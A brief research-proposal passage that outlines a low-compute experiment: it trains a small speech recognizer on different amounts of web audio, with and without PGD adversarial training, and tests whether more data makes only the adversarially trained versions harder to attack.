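Researchers could test the main question without much compute by training the same small recognizer on different amounts of web audio, with and without PGD, and attacking every version. If speech recognizers behave like image models, more audio would make only the versions trained with PGD much harder to attack.
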